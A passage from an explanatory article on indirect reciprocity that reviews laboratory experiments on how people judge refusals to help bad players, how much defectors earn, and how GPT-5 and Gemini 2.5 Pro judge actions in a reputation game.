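In *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019) model a donor who sees what the recipient last did and what that recipient's partner had done before, which allows 16 possible strategies. In every stable cooperative outcome, several strategies coexist, including one that helps everyone except those who refused to help someone who had helped. More than 75% of participants in their laboratory experiment used one of the four strategies that the model predicted. That figure combines all four strategies, so it is not the share who excused refusals to help people who had themselves refused.

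Gaudeul and colleagues also cite a historical case that the economist Avner Greif described in 1989. In the 11th century, a coalition of Mediterranean traders agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of its members. If that agent later traded on their own account, other agents could cheat them without the coalition counting it as cheating. This rule goes further than the donation game, where the excuse covers only a refusal to help.

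### The order and cost of information

People may use the same facts differently depending on which they see first. In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation* (Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2018), 152 Japanese students played more than 50 rounds with computer-controlled partners. A student who helped gave up 100 points and the recipient gained 300, the same ratio as in the running example. Before each decision, students could open up to four of ten pieces of information about the recipient for free. Five described the recipient's past actions, and the other five described how helpful the people affected by those actions had been.

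When students first saw that the recipient had refused to help someone, that person's past influenced their decision. The estimated effect is negative, so students helped less if the person refused had been more helpful, as they would if they excused refusals to help bad players. (The caption to the paper's flowchart gives the opposite direction.) When students first saw that the recipient had dealt with a bad player, whether the recipient had helped or refused no longer made a significant difference.

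Okada and colleagues call this selective inattention and connect it to Sasaki and colleagues' Staying norm, under which dealings with bad players leave a reputation unchanged. That norm fits the neutral ratings of justified refusals but conflicts with people's approval of helping bad recipients. The students also chose the order in which they viewed the information, so those who looked first at the recipient's partner may have been a different kind of player.

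People are more selective about the information they request when they have to pay for it. In the Dutch experiment, donors asked for less information when it cost points than when it was free, even though the charge was only 5 points, a fortieth of the cost of helping. When they had to pay, 87.5% of their requests were about refusals, compared with 62.5% when information was free. Average helping was 60% with free information, 51% with costly information and 48% with none, but these differences were not statistically significant. Helping declined over the game when information was costly or unavailable. When it was free, helping fell only in the last rounds.

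### What defectors earned

*Indirect punishment and generosity towards strangers* (Ule, Schram and colleagues, 2009) measured how well defectors do among real people. Its 140 participants played 100 rounds in groups of ten, with the same cost and benefit of helping as in the later Dutch experiment. For a small price, donors could see information about the people their recipient had been paired with as a donor. They could also pay 50 francs, the experimental currency, to "hurt" the recipient. This took 250 francs from the recipient in eight groups and had no effect on the recipient's earnings in the other six.

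| Strategy | Share when hurting was symbolic | Earnings per round | Share when hurting was harmful | Earnings per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 9.6% | 23.69 | 10.5% | 6.16 |
| Cautious defection | 7.7% | 17.55 | 10.5% | 14.23 |
| Image scoring, without hurting | 50.0% | 14.27 | 39.5% | 14.80 |
| Standing, without hurting | 25.0% | 11.29 | 17.1% | 13.80 |
| Always help | 7.7% | 4.79 | 9.2% | 7.51 |

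The shares cover only participants whom the researchers could classify. Another 13% of those in the harmful version hurt others as part of their strategy, and they were among the lowest earners.

Defectors earned the most when people could only refuse to help them, as the theory predicts when the benefit of helping is this low. Helping returned 1.25 times its cost, so discriminators would have to make up at least 80% of the population to outperform ALLD, even without errors. Here the two discriminating strategies together made up 75%. When hurting was harmful, donors hurt defectors 12.8% of the time. That would take about 16 francs per round from a defector, which is close to the whole drop in defectors' earnings.

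Image scorers outnumbered followers of standing by about two to one, so it matters how many people need to excuse refusals. Suppose a share $f$ of observers excuse every refusal of a bad recipient, the rest judge by image scoring, and everyone accepts the verdict of one randomly chosen observer. If $f$ is 25% in the running example ($b = 3$, $c = 1$, 5% assessment errors), about 85% of discriminators are in good standing, compared with 50% if nobody excuses refusals. Discriminators earn 1.69 and a rare ALLD player earns 0.25, but ALLC earns 1.85 and can invade. Discriminators can keep out ALLC only if $f$ is above 63%. With the same error rate and the benefit-to-cost ratio in the Dutch experiments, 11% would be enough. A minority who excuse refusals can therefore raise cooperation considerably, but at high benefit-to-cost ratios it may take a majority to keep out unconditional cooperators,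 who open the way to defectors.

### Language models as judges

Researchers have begun to ask language models the same question. Pires and colleagues (2025) studied two-player settings, and Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge actions in their three-player game, with 50 runs for each situation. Given only the rules, the players' reputations and neutral labels for the two actions, both models judged much like image scoring, approving of contributing and disapproving of refusing in almost every case. They excused more refusals after the researchers described the leading eight or explained that the norm had to resist free riders, especially if both co-players were bad. If only one was bad, they still approved of a good player's refusal in only a minority of runs, although cooperation in that game depends on excusing it.
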